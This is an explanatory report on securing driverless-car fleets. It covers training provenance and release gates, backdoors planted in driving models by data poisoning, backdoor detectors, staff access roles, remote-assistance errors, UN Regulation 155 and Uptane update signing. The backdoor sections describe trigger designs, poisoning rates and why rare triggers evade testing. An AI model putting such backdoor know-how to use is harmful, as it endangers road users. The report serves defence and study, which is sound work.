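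Signing should happen early because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns of this risk and recommends a signed statement at both points. It distinguishes between claims that a file is unaltered, claims that a particular process produced it, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. A signature ties each claim to an identity, but it does not make the model perform well. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly warns that a valid record of how software was built does not automatically prove that a person with the right to approve it did so.

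Engineers can test whether the training record is true by training the model again from the recorded inputs. A repeated build of ordinary software can produce an identical file, but training is harder to repeat exactly because many processors add numbers in parallel, and differences in the order of addition change the rounding. Engineers can often force repeatable arithmetic, though this slows training. Otherwise, two runs from the same inputs will give different weights, and engineers have to compare how the models behave. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses cryptographic proofs to show which batches of data and which updates a run used. Both methods check only whether the record matches the model, so if the recorded data are poisoned, retraining will reproduce the poisoned model.

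The final check is the release gate, a program that blocks any model whose record is incomplete or doesn't match the approved inputs. It must block by default, with no exception for a record that is "still being generated", because engineers will use that exception when they are in a hurry.

### One altered weight

Sisask and colleagues' reward offers 0.25 points about every five seconds and has a maximum penalty of 1 point for crossing a red stop line. Leaving aside discounting and the risk of a collision, a car facing a 15-second wait could earn about 0.75 points by driving on. With the full 1-point penalty, it would lose 0.25 points overall, so it waits. If an engineer changed the maximum penalty to 0.1, the car would gain 0.65 points and training would favour running the light.

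The dataset hashes do not reveal the edit, because the data have not changed. If the engineer submits the edit for review, the reviewer sees one changed number and has to recognise what it does. If the engineer skips review and edits a copy on the training machine, an isolated job still fetches the approved file, so the change has no effect.

The engineer might instead override the setting when launching the job. SLSA lists outside parameters of this kind as a separate threat in software builds. The altered weight enters training, but the service records the settings it used, and the gate detects that their hash differs from the approved one. This check works only if the service writes the record and signs it with a key that the engineer cannot use. An engineer who could write the record by hand would enter the approved hash, and the forgery would go undetected until somebody retrained the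 model from the approved settings and found that the new model stopped at red lights where the altered one did not.

Suppose the culprit is the approver, who describes the change as routine tuning and signs it off. The job fetches the approved file, which contains 0.1. The record is accurate, the signature is valid, retraining reproduces the model, and the model passes the gate. All the controls have worked, but they prove only that the cars are running the approved model.

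Requiring a second reviewer helps if that person is independent and understands the reward. SLSA can reduce the risk from insiders this way, but the specification does not address an organisation that deliberately produces malicious software. Recording the approver's name in an append-only log would help investigators later. Before release, the best remaining protection is to have people the approver does not control test the car's behaviour. They would probably catch this change, because red lights are common and a model that runs them will fail ordinary tests.

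### Backdoored driving models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present. An attacker can create one through data poisoning, which means planting misleading examples in the training data. This can work even if every approver is honest and the provenance record is complete and accurate.

Shuai and colleagues tested a system in which a world model predicts the next few frames of video and a second model plans the car's path from that prediction. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider with a yellow helmet approaches and is then missing from later frames. These clips made up 5% of the world model's training windows. The researchers left the planner's training data clean.

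When the rider was in view, the poisoned world model predicted a road without the rider and the planner kept going in 86.2% of tests, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. With half as much poison, the poisoned model's rate was still 70%. On ordinary scenes, the poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean model on video quality and path error.

This was an open-loop test. The researchers scored planned paths against recorded scenes, without driving them in a real or simulated car. They measured whether the paths went forward when the car should have yielded, but did not measure collisions. The test covered one system and one trigger.

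Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of a driving agent's training data, using the movements of other cars as the trigger. When two cars passed the agent's car at the same time, one on each side, the agent turned sharply left. They ran 100 simulated trips in each condition and measured how often the car failed to complete the trip.

| Roads | Clean agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, no trigger | Poisoned agent, two cars pass |
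|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Hard | 18% | 33% | 100% |

The poisoned agent's performance on the hard roads might have made a tester suspicious, but on the medium roads it did better than the clean agent. A more complicated trigger, in which one car braked while another overtook, worked less reliably. With this trigger, the poisoned agent's failure rate was 90% on easy roads and 56% on hard ones. The main results give the clean agent's failure rate only without the trigger, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from the difficult traffic itself. The simulator gave the agent a ready-made description of its surroundings instead of raw sensor readings. A real perception system would add noise, which could weaken the trigger.

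Other experiments targeted perception. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) attacked four lane-detection models with a trigger that looks like mud, and their accuracy on clean images fell only slightly. The attack was noticeably less effective on one model than on the others. *CIS-BA* (2025) used the relation between two objects as the trigger, so there was no strange patch or sticker to notice.

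### Why ordinary test scores miss a rare trigger

An average score weights each scene by how often it occurs in the test. Shuai and colleagues' validation set has 6,019 short clips. If a trigger occurs naturally in one clip in 10,000, a random set of that size has about a 55% chance of containing no example. If the set contains one example and the model fails on it, the pass rate falls by less than 0.02 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

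If the situation that triggers an accidental defect is rare in representative tests, it should also be rare on the road. This reasoning doesn't apply to a backdoor, because whoever planted it can produce the trigger at will, in front of as many cars as they like, and every car with that release will respond.

Testers can search for triggers, but they have to guess what to look for. Imprecise backdoors are easier to find because inputs similar to the trigger can set them off. Shuai and colleagues' model also failed in 24.6% of tests with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle, so a team that tried riders in assorted clothing would have had a fair chance of noticing a problem. Attackers can make the trigger more specific. Chen and colleagues' agent at first misbehaved whenever it met traffic that resembled the trigger. After they added counterexamples to its training, it failed in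 0%, 9% and 11% of such trips on the easy, medium and hard roads. In *CIS-BA*, the backdoor triggered falsely in 0.47% to 3.92% of video frames, mostly when the objects were almost in the trigger position.

### Detectors and their false alarms

Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. One smoothed the recorded movements of other vehicles, to blur any planted pattern. It cut the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the backdoor made the car brake, but had no effect when the backdoor made it turn left. The other limited how much unusual examples could change the model's weights, but the car still failed every time, apparently because the poisoned examples did not look unusual enough.

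Many established backdoor detectors were designed for image classification, where each picture has one label. A driving system has to find many objects in one picture, and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that these methods do not transfer to that task. Methods designed for object detection do better. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) tested one called TRACE on several attacks against the YOLO object detector. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.877. The best of five older methods scored 0.665. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Attacks would be far rarer on the road, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

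How disruptive false alarms are depends on where the detector runs. The image-classification study *TED-LaST* (2025) set its threshold so that 5% of clean inputs raise an alarm, a rate it describes as acceptable in practice. In a car that processes ten frames a second, that would be one false alarm every two seconds, too many for the car to stop each time. The same rate might be tolerable for screening training data, though a set of a million clean clips would leave 50,000 for people or other software to check.

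A third approach examines the model's weights without waiting for a trigger to appear. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which did not study driving, examined how fine-tuning had changed each model. Its detector found every backdoored model, but in one run it also flagged two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When the detector corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

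That is encouraging, but the test included only six clean models, and zero false alarms in six is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The method also needs models the auditor already knows are clean. A fleet developer could easily repeat the original error, because developers change their training settings between releases for ordinary reasons, and a detector calibrated on last year's settings could flag the change as tampering.

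### Has it happened in a fleet?

None of these experiments involved unauthorised retraining in a deployed driving fleet. In June 2018 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, emailed employees to allege that one of them had carried out "extensive and damaging sabotage", but the well-known allegation did not concern driving models or vehicles on the road. Fleishman (2018) reported in *Elon Musk Claims Employee Sabotage at Tesla in Midnight Memo* that Musk claimed the employee had used invented user names to change the code of the Tesla Manufacturing Operating System, which appears to be the company's factory software.

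The employee, Martin Tripp, told the press that he had not hacked the system and was a whistleblower (AutoGuide, *Alleged Tesla Saboteur Says He's Actually a Whistleblower*, 2018). Tesla sued him, and he denied all the allegations and countersued for defamation (Fleishman, *Tesla Ex-Employee Who Says He’s a Whistleblower Countersues Company for Defamation*, 2018).

The court case did not settle whether there was sabotage. A judge narrowed Tesla's claims but allowed one under a Nevada computer-crimes law to continue, according to Reuters' *Judge narrows Tesla lawsuit against former employee, dismisses defamation counterclaim*. She dismissed Tripp's defamation counterclaim because he had not shown "actual malice", which means knowing a statement is false or recklessly ignoring that possibility (Insurance Journal, *Former Tesla Employee Settles Over Theft of Trade Secrets*, 2020). The dismissal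 therefore does not establish that the statement was true. Burnson (2020), in *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up*, reported that Tripp agreed that year to pay $400,000 and admitted breaking trade-secret laws and confidentiality agreements. Those admissions concern what he disclosed to reporters, not changes to code.

This evidence includes no fleet case, but that is weak reassurance. A company that found an unreviewed retraining before it caused harm might have little reason to publish it, and a company without provenance records might never find it. The detail about invented user names is disputed, but it points to a practical weakness. If someone could create accounts freely, a record could be complete and correctly signed and still name an approver who does not exist.

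## Who should be allowed to change or command the vehicles?

A provenance record names the accounts that approved a change, so investigators can trust it only if the operator controls who holds those accounts and what each one can do. Access control also matters for accounts that cannot change a model, because someone can make a whole fleet dangerous by enlarging the area where it may drive, or a single car dangerous by giving a wrong answer to its request for remote assistance.

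### Nine powers and who should hold them

An operator should attach a separate permission to each of these powers:

- editing the training data, the objective or the settings of a training run
- approving a release
- signing it
- sending it to vehicles
- changing maps or operating limits, such as the streets and weather in which the fleet may drive
- giving remote assistance
- reading logs
- opening a diagnostic port, the socket through which a workshop reads and changes a car's electronics
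- creating accounts and granting permissions.

Anyone who can create accounts can gain every other permission, because they can set up an account with any permission and use it under an invented name. Driving logs and access logs also need separate permissions. Developers need driving logs to find faults and train models. Access logs record what staff did, and the person who audits them should not be able to take any of the recorded actions.

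The table shows one workable way to divide powers among roles. "Yes" marks the power that a role exists to use. "Never" marks a power that nobody in the role should also hold. A dash marks a power that the role does not need, but that would not by itself let one person defeat a check.

| Role | Edit training | Approve | Sign | Send | Maps and limits | Assist | Audit logs | Open port | Grant access |
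|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Yes | Never | Never | – | – | – | Never | – | Never |
| Safety approver | Never | Yes | Never | – | Never | – | Never | – | Never |
| Signing officer | Never | Never | Yes | Never | Never | – | Never | Never | Never |
| Deployment engineer | – | – | Never | Yes | – | – | Never | – | Never |
| Map and limits editor | – | Never | Never | – | Yes | Never | Never | – | Never |
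| Remote assistant | – | – | – | – | Never | Yes | Never | – | Never |
| Log auditor | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Yes | Never | Never |
| Workshop technician | – | – | Never | – | – | – | Never | Yes | Never |
| Access administrator | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never | Yes |

The most dangerous combination of permissions is signing software releases and sending them to vehicles. A car can check that a release has a valid signature, but not that the approval meeting took place, so a person with both permissions could install unreviewed software across the fleet. Someone who could sign releases and use a car's diagnostic port could do the same one car at a time. If traffic were building up behind a stopped car, a remote assistant who could also edit the operating limits might remove the limit that stopped it.

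Five people could cover all nine powers without breaking a rule in the table, but at least one of them would have to hold three powers, and there would be no cover for absences. In many companies an automatic service will do the signing, so whoever can change that service's rules effectively holds the power to sign.

### What the controls cost

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. Permissions can be limited by vehicle as well as by action. A remote assistant, for example, needs access only to the car that asked for help, and only until the request closes. The drawback is that people discover a missing permission when they urgently need it. Administrators then tend to grant permissions too freely and forget to remove them, so someone has to review them regularly.

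Two-person approval blocks a change until a second authorised person confirms it. This protects against both stolen accounts and dishonest employees, but a second person must be available. Suppose each approver independently has a 90% chance of responding within ten minutes. A change that needs two particular people will miss that deadline about 19% of the time. If any two of four people on call can approve it, the figure falls to about 0.4%, but an attacker who needs two accounts can then target any of the four.

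Short-lived access expires after one task or one shift, so a stolen login eventually stops working even if nobody notices the theft. But staff then depend on the service that issues the access. If that service fails during an incident, they may be locked out. An intruder who controls the service can issue any permission to anyone.

The signing key is usually kept in a hardware security module, a device that signs files but never releases the key, so an intruder can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Someone who reaches the module through a valid account can still use it to sign a bad release. The operator also needs a spare module in another building, with equally strict controls, because a broken device could otherwise delay an urgent fix.

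In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an entry, the later hashes no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the operator should regularly give the latest one to an outside party to keep. Logging causes almost no delay, and the main burden is the time people spend reading the log. If nobody reads it, the operator will discover misuse only after something else has gone wrong.

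### Emergency access

A delay matters more when the fault appears often. A fleet that drives two million miles a week covers about 12,000 miles an hour on average, or 4,000 miles while staff wait twenty minutes for a second approval. A fault that appears once in a million miles has about a 0.4% chance of appearing during that wait, while one that appears once in a thousand miles will appear about four times. When the alarm comes, staff often won't know how frequent the fault is.

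The rules can make it easier to reduce what the fleet does than to expand it. One person on call could stop new trips, close a district to the cars or lower their maximum speed. Lifting any of these restrictions would require two people. The emergency account could not sign new software, widen the operating limits, create accounts or erase logs.

Emergency access can be quick if the second person's check comes afterwards. The employee logs in with a physical security key, types a one-line reason and gets access immediately. The system alerts the safety approver and the log auditor at the same time. Access ends after thirty minutes unless a second person extends it. By the next working day, the auditor compares what the employee did with the reason given. Managers should not punish well-meant false alarms, because employees who expect punishment will hesitate. Staff also need to practise the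 procedure, since they may first have to use it in the middle of the night.

Halting the whole fleet is an exception to the rule that restricting it is safe. An intruder or a panicking employee who stopped every car where it stood could block junctions and ambulances across a city. One solution is to let one person halt the cars in a single district, but require two people to approve halting the whole fleet. This would slow the response to a fault that was dangerous everywhere at once. How much of the fleet one person should be able to halt depends on how safely the cars can pull over, so the limit will differ between fleets.

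### Weaknesses in carmakers' websites

These controls achieve little if a website gives an outsider the powers of an employee. Security researchers have found such websites at several carmakers. Sam Curry's *Hacking Kia* describes how his team obtained a dealer's powers over Kia cars in June 2024. His *Hacking Subaru* describes how he and Shubham Shah took over a Subaru employee's account that November.

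A newer case became public on 7 November 2026. Early that year, Shah and Curry found a default password still working on the login servers of two car brands (Infosecurity Magazine, *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars*, 2026). They agreed not to name the brands. They could have taken over any customer account on those servers (Cybernews, *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*). *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* (Tom's Hardware) gives the regions affected.

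| Case | What the access allowed | Vehicles in reach | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia, 2024 | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop | Nearly all Kias made after 2013, with fewer functions on older cars | 64 days |
| Subaru, 2024 | The same, plus a year of location history | Connected Subarus in the US, Canada and Japan | 16 hours |
| Two unnamed brands, 2026 | Locate, lock, unlock, start and stop | One brand's US cars; the other's in the US, Canada and Australia | About 2 hours, but unclear for a separate Australian flaw |

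The word "nearly" in the Kia row may overstate the attack's reach. Curry writes that it worked on almost any Kia made after 2013, but his list of models shows that attackers could only have located many of the older cars and could not have reached some at all. None of the accounts gives the number of vehicles affected. For comparison, Curry recalls that research about two years earlier found flaws at more than a dozen car companies that exposed an estimated 15.5 million vehicles to similar commands.

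Repair times vary. Kia told the researchers on 14 August, after four reminders, that it had fixed a problem they had reported on 11 June. The separate Australian flaw, which Shah studied in July 2026, involved administrator credentials written into the software. Tom's Hardware describes the flaws as quickly fixed, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Shah does not say whether anyone has fixed the Australian one. A short repair time does not show how long a flaw existed before a researcher found it.

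It is also hard to establish that nobody else used the access. Kia told Curry's team that it had found no malicious use, and Curry reports none at Subaru. But he explains that a Subaru employee in Texas could look up a Californian customer's billing details without raising any alarm, because such searches were part of the job. An intruder using that employee's account would have left similar log entries. The published accounts of the 2026 case don't report any malicious use or mention whether the researchers looked for it.

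That case also shows why access should expire. According to Infosecurity Magazine, changing an account's login details left the owner's existing app session open, so the owner would have noticed nothing. If a thief had held that session, a new password might not have locked them out.

None of the researchers reported control over steering, brakes or driving software, and the cars were ordinary connected cars, not a driverless fleet. Curry took part in all three main cases, so the cases are poor evidence of how common such flaws are. They do show that a single account could give someone access to cars across whole countries. A driverless operator has more reason to prevent this, because its remote staff can tell an empty car to move.

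### Remote assistance as a form of command

Remote assistants do not steer, but their advice can have large effects. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American federal accident investigator. The student had already walked to the side of the road, but the same directions could have been disastrous if someone had been lying under the car.

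On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a single word was enough to release a Waymo that was waiting for a school bus. At about 7:55 a.m., the empty car was driving east on a street without a central divider. The bus, facing the other way, had stopped to pick up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so Texas law required the car to wait.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. There was no crash.

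NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not establish what the agent could see or whether the software checked the agent's answer against its own sensor readings. Five other drivers also passed the bus, so the scene may have been easy to misread, or the drivers may have ignored the law. Still, the car had stopped correctly, and it drove off after the agent, who was not steering it, gave it a wrong answer.

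The distinction between advising and steering is therefore too weak a basis for permissions. It would be better to set them by what each answer allows the car to do. A single agent should be able to keep a car stopped, call for help or ask the car to pull over. An answer that removes a reason for stopping, or lets the car move off after a collision, should need confirmation from either the car's own sensors or a second agent who has not seen the first reply. No remote worker should be able to switch off collision checks or send a car outside its operational design domain (ODD).

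A second opinion might take half a minute. Beside a school bus the delay does almost no harm, since the law requires the car to wait anyway, but it could be fatal for a car stopped on a railway crossing. The operator therefore has to decide which situations require a second opinion. Two agents looking at the same blurred picture may also make the same mistake, so a clearer view from another camera could help more than another person. And if the car has mistaken a parked yellow lorry for a school bus, somebody must eventually be able to release the car.

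The Austin event is relevant to judging Waymo's software fix for cars passing school buses, which the company said it had completed eight weeks earlier, on 17 November 2025. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) connects the agent's part in the event with a federal inquiry into whether the fix worked. The inquiry will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026). If wrong answers from remote staff contributed to those incidents, a better school-bus detector would not be enough unless the car could also reject a wrong answer. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has separately raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote staff.

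### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

Many countries outside the United States require carmakers to manage access as part of vehicle approval, under *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Before a manufacturer can get approval for each vehicle type, it normally needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes and responsibilities through which it handles cyber risk. The certificate lasts at most three years. The approval authority can check the system at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

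The management system must cover a vehicle type from development through production and until no vehicle of that type is still in use. The manufacturer must identify and assess risks, test its protections, keep the assessment current and monitor vehicles continually for attacks. It must report the results at least once a year. It must also deal with threats and vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation sets no number of days. A response within sixteen hours would surely pass, but the authority would have to judge whether 64 days was reasonable.

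An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and the first is staff who abuse their privileges on the vehicles' back-end servers. Others include stolen signing keys, deleted logs, harmful devices plugged into diagnostic ports, and passwords left over from development. The corresponding protections include least privilege, secure key storage, and security controls on remote access and external ports. Manufacturers must also log actions and access related to managing the security functions, but that wording does not clearly cover a map edit or a remote assistant's answer.

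UNECE asks only for "security controls" that minimise the risk of abuse by staff. It does not prescribe two-person approval, a time limit on staff access or a procedure for emergencies. This leaves room for companies of different sizes and for new techniques, but two manufacturers can hold the same certificate with very different protection against insiders. Because the regulation concerns cyber threats, it can require controls on who may log in as a remote assistant, but it largely does not cover an authorised agent who gives a wrong answer by mistake.

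The manufacturer has to show how it manages risks from contracted suppliers, service providers and its own subsidiaries. The British Vehicle Certification Agency explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain the approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to any supplier that could introduce a risk, and contracts should reflect those risks. This matters for driverless taxis because the company that builds the car may not write the driving software or employ the remote staff. The car in Austin was a Jaguar with Waymo's system. If Jaguar held the approval under a similar arrangement in a country that applies the regulation, it would have to account for security risks from Waymo's servers and staff accounts, even though Waymo controlled them.

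## How does a vehicle recognise a genuine update, and how are stolen credentials revoked?

A car has to check each update itself, mainly with digital signatures, because permissions on the operator's servers do not protect it from software that arrives by another route, such as a fake server or a workshop laptop.

A signer has two linked keys. The private key stays secret, usually inside a hardware security module, while every car holds a copy of the public key. To sign a release, the module uses the private key to compute a signature, a short string of data, from the file's hash. The car hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that hash. If anyone has altered the file, the hash changes and the check fails. A thief who extracts the public key from a car can't use it to sign updates, because it can only check signatures.

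A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key to sign the file, but not that the file is recent or meant for this car. An attacker who cannot forge a signature could still send a genuine two-year-old release containing a flaw that the operator has since fixed.

Secure boot repeats the signature check whenever a computer starts. Code fixed in the chip checks the bootloader, the small program that loads everything else. The bootloader checks the operating system, which checks the driving software. If someone had replaced that software since installation, the computer would not run it.

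Each boot stage must read the next file before checking it, and an error in the reading code can defeat the whole chain of checks. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the security firm Binarly had found six such errors in U-Boot, a bootloader used in devices ranging from home routers to data-centre hardware. Four can crash the device. The other two could let an attacker run their own code before U-Boot has checked the signature, although the attacker must first get U-Boot to read a malicious file.

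### Two repositories and four signing roles

Uptane is an open framework for vehicle updates. Many people in the industry consider it the de facto standard, according to *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025). Uptane's designers assumed that attackers would eventually steal a key, and tried to limit what they could do with it.

A car can contain more than 100 electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run part of the vehicle. Under Uptane, a primary ECU downloads updates, checks them and passes them to the secondary ECUs, which run their own checks.

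Updates involve two servers. The image repository holds the releases, which staff sign with keys they keep offline. The director repository selects the release each car should install. It responds to cars automatically, so its everyday keys have to be online. A car's primary ECU proceeds with an update only if both repositories list the same file with the same hash, so an intruder who controls only one of them cannot make the car install their own software.

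Each repository has four signing roles with their own keys. They sign metadata, which are small files describing the releases.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Example of signatures needed on the image repository |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many must sign for each | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each release | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets files | 1 of 2 |
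| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the latest snapshot file | 1 of 2 |

These numbers come from Uptane's deployment guidance, which leaves the final choice to the manufacturer. The root keys can replace all the others, so they should stay offline for both repositories. A carmaker can also delegate part of the targets role, for example by letting a brake supplier sign software only for its own brakes. Whoever holds these keys should not also be able to send releases to cars.

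### What the car checks before installing

The primary ECU sends the director a signed list of the software on the car. The Uptane standard then requires a series of checks, which in simplified form are:

1. **Time.** The ECU gets the time from a secure source. If an attacker could set its clock back, expired files would look current. Uptane's guidance advises against relying on GPS, because attackers can fake the civilian signal.
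2. **Root.** The ECU looks for a newer root file. It accepts one only if enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys have signed it, which stops an attacker from introducing keys of their own.
3. **Timestamp.** The ECU checks the signature, version number and expiry date. The expiry date limits a freeze attack, in which someone keeps sending genuine but old metadata so that the car never learns about a fix.
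4. **Snapshot.** The file must match the hash in the timestamp file. This helps to stop a mix-and-match attack, which combines genuine pieces of software that do not work together, such as a new planner and an old perception model.
5. **Targets.** The ECU checks the signatures, version and expiry date again. It also confirms that every ECU named in the director's file is actually in the car.
6. **Comparison.** The ECU carries out the same metadata checks for the image repository and compares the two descriptions of the release. This stops someone who controls only the director from installing software of their own.
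7. **The release.** The ECU downloads no more data than the metadata specify, so an attacker cannot fill its storage. It then checks the file's hash and whether the software suits the hardware. A release counter must be no lower than before, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old release with a known flaw, but also complicates a deliberate rollback.

The car installs the release when it is safe to do so, for example while parked, and signs a report of the result.

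No check can guarantee that an update arrives, because an attacker can block the car's connection. The car can detect only that its metadata have expired or that a download is suspiciously slow.

Small secondary ECUs may not have the computing power for all these steps, so Uptane allows them to do "partial verification", checking only the time and the director's targets file. Someone with the director's targets key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on such a unit. The unit also doesn't process root files, so it has no truly secure way to learn that a key is no longer valid. Partial verification would be unwise for a driverless car's brakes, steering or driving computer.

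Uptane does not cover physical tampering with an ECU outside the vehicle or software that someone corrupted before signing. If an engineer retrained a model without approval and the key holders signed it, the model would pass every check on the list. The provenance record and the release gate have to catch that change earlier.

### Security analyses of Uptane

The most extensive recent analysis, *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and Tinelli, 2024), searched the design for flaws by combining two automated tools: one that explores the states a system can reach and one that reasons about cryptographic messages. It found all five known vulnerabilities and six new ones. The body that maintains Uptane acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to the specification.

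Correcting the Uptane specification does not by itself fix the cars, because Uptane has no official software and each manufacturer has to change its own implementation or get its supplier to do so. Hagen and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Kirk and colleagues generated attacks from a model of Uptane and ran them against its reference implementation on test hardware. The defences worked against the modelled attacks, but freeze attacks and spoofing became possible when developers left out some checks, such as the one for expiry dates. An operator therefore has to test the software in its own cars rather than rely on an analysis of the standard.

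Hagen and colleagues analysed a competing framework, UniSUF, and concluded that it met its security requirements. One of the team, Kim Strandberg of Volvo Cars, had helped to introduce UniSUF in 2021. The team's model assumes that an attacker can delay messages only for a limited time. This may be reasonable for analysing a protocol, but it excludes one of the simplest ways to keep a car on unsafe software, which is to block updates indefinitely. The team also argued that an update always finishes, but did not prove this mechanically.

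### How much a second key helps

Formal analysis cannot show how likely an operator is to lose its keys. Suppose any two of three keys can sign a release, and each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves take at least two is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The operator can also lose one key and still sign releases with the other two.

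Thefts are often not independent. All three keys may be stored in the same building or the same model of security module, or protected by one administrator's password. If there is also a 0.5% yearly chance of an event that exposes all three, the total risk rises to about 0.53%, nearly 18 times the earlier figure. Requiring five keys out of eight would not help much if one event could expose all eight. A forger may not even need to steal a key, since two honest key holders might sign the same bad file by mistake.

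The risk also builds up if nobody notices a theft. If the keys are not replaced for five years, each has about a 4.9% chance of being stolen, and there is about a 0.7% chance that thieves will have at least two of the three. Replacing all the keys every year would reduce the 0.7% chance to about 0.15%, assuming that the cars stop accepting the old keys.

Uptane's guidance allows one key per role for the director's online keys, because an intruder who controlled the server could use every key stored there. Separating the keys between organisations gives better protection, because one break-in is less likely to expose them all. *Offline FoundriesFactory TUF Keys* describes an update service whose production devices need one signature from the provider's online key and another from the customer's offline key.

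### Four kinds of credential

The right response to a theft depends on which credential the thief took.

| Credential | What it proves | What a thief could do | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff account | A person may use a system | Anything the account's permissions allow | Disable the account and end its open sessions |
| Signing key | The key holder approved a file | Sign files that cars may accept, if enough other signatures are present | Publish a root or delegation file with a replacement key |
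| Vehicle certificate or ECU key | A message comes from a particular car or ECU | Impersonate it and send false reports about its software | Make servers reject it, then install a new one at a workshop |
| Vehicle-to-vehicle certificate | A message to nearby traffic comes from an approved vehicle | Send false warnings or positions | Stop issuing new ones and tell other vehicles to reject the old ones |

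An engineer who has copied a signing key can still use it after their account is disabled, and replacing the key does not log out an intruder.

Vehicle-to-vehicle certificates are the hardest for a fleet operator to revoke alone, because the cars that must reject them may belong to other people. These certificates often expire quickly and are replaced regularly to make cars harder to track, so part of the remedy is to stop issuing new ones. A driverless car should also check warnings from other vehicles against its own sensors where it can.

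### Revoking stolen signing keys

Suppose an operator discovers that an intruder has had access to its director server for two days. The root keys were offline, so the intruder probably has only the timestamp, snapshot and targets keys.

The operator first freezes releases, so that nobody signs or sends new driving software. It must also move the automatic renewal of metadata to a clean server, because the metadata may expire after only a day.

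Next, staff work out what an intruder could do with the stolen keys. The intruder could direct cars to install incompatible combinations of existing releases. An intruder who could also reach a car's internal network could install malicious software on ECUs that do partial verification, but could not get newly written software past the primary ECU. Theft of the image repository's keys would be more serious, because the intruder could then make altered software look genuine.

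The holders of the root keys then sign a new root file that lists replacements for the stolen keys. If, for example, five of eight holders must sign, the operator needs to be able to reach five of them at any hour. A thief with enough root keys could sign a rival root file, and the operator could no longer rely on repairing the cars over the network. Old root keys need protection even after they are replaced, because a car that has been offline will accept them until it receives the newer root files.

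To replace the old metadata, the operator publishes new metadata signed with the new keys, because it cannot change the expiry date in a file that a car already holds. Once a car has the new root file, it rejects anything signed with the stolen keys. It also deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files if their keys have changed. This deletion repairs the damage from a fast-forward attack, which The Update Framework, the general-purpose system that Uptane extends, defines as arbitrarily raising version numbers. Otherwise, the car could reject the operator's genuine files because their version numbers were lower than those in its saved files.

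Short expiry times give little protection against a thief who has the timestamp key. If the thief can also block a car's connection to the real server, they can sign new timestamp files with later dates. The car will accept these files until its root file expires, which could take a year under Uptane's example settings. Toradex's *Offline Signing Keys*, the documentation for an Uptane-based product, recommends one to three years for root files. A shorter period would limit the damage, but the root key holders would have to meet more often to renew the file.

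The operator also ends active sessions, including staff logins and connections between servers, and revokes access tokens. If the intruder came in through a staff account, the operator should close that account immediately, without waiting for the earlier steps, because the intruder might otherwise copy the replacement keys too.

Staff then check everything signed since Sunday, or since an earlier date if they cannot show when the theft happened. They can compare the image repository with an offline backup and look up which software the director chose for each car. Uptane's guidance recommends letting the director's automated processes add records but not change or delete them, which would prevent an intruder who hijacked only those processes from erasing the evidence.

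Finally, the operator confirms that every car has received the new keys. Each car sends a signed report for every ECU, but the standard does not require the report to include the root file's version number. An operator would be wise to add it. A car checks the image repository for a new root file only when the director offers it an update. If the image keys have changed and no release is due, Uptane's guidance suggests sending a dummy update that only raises a version number.

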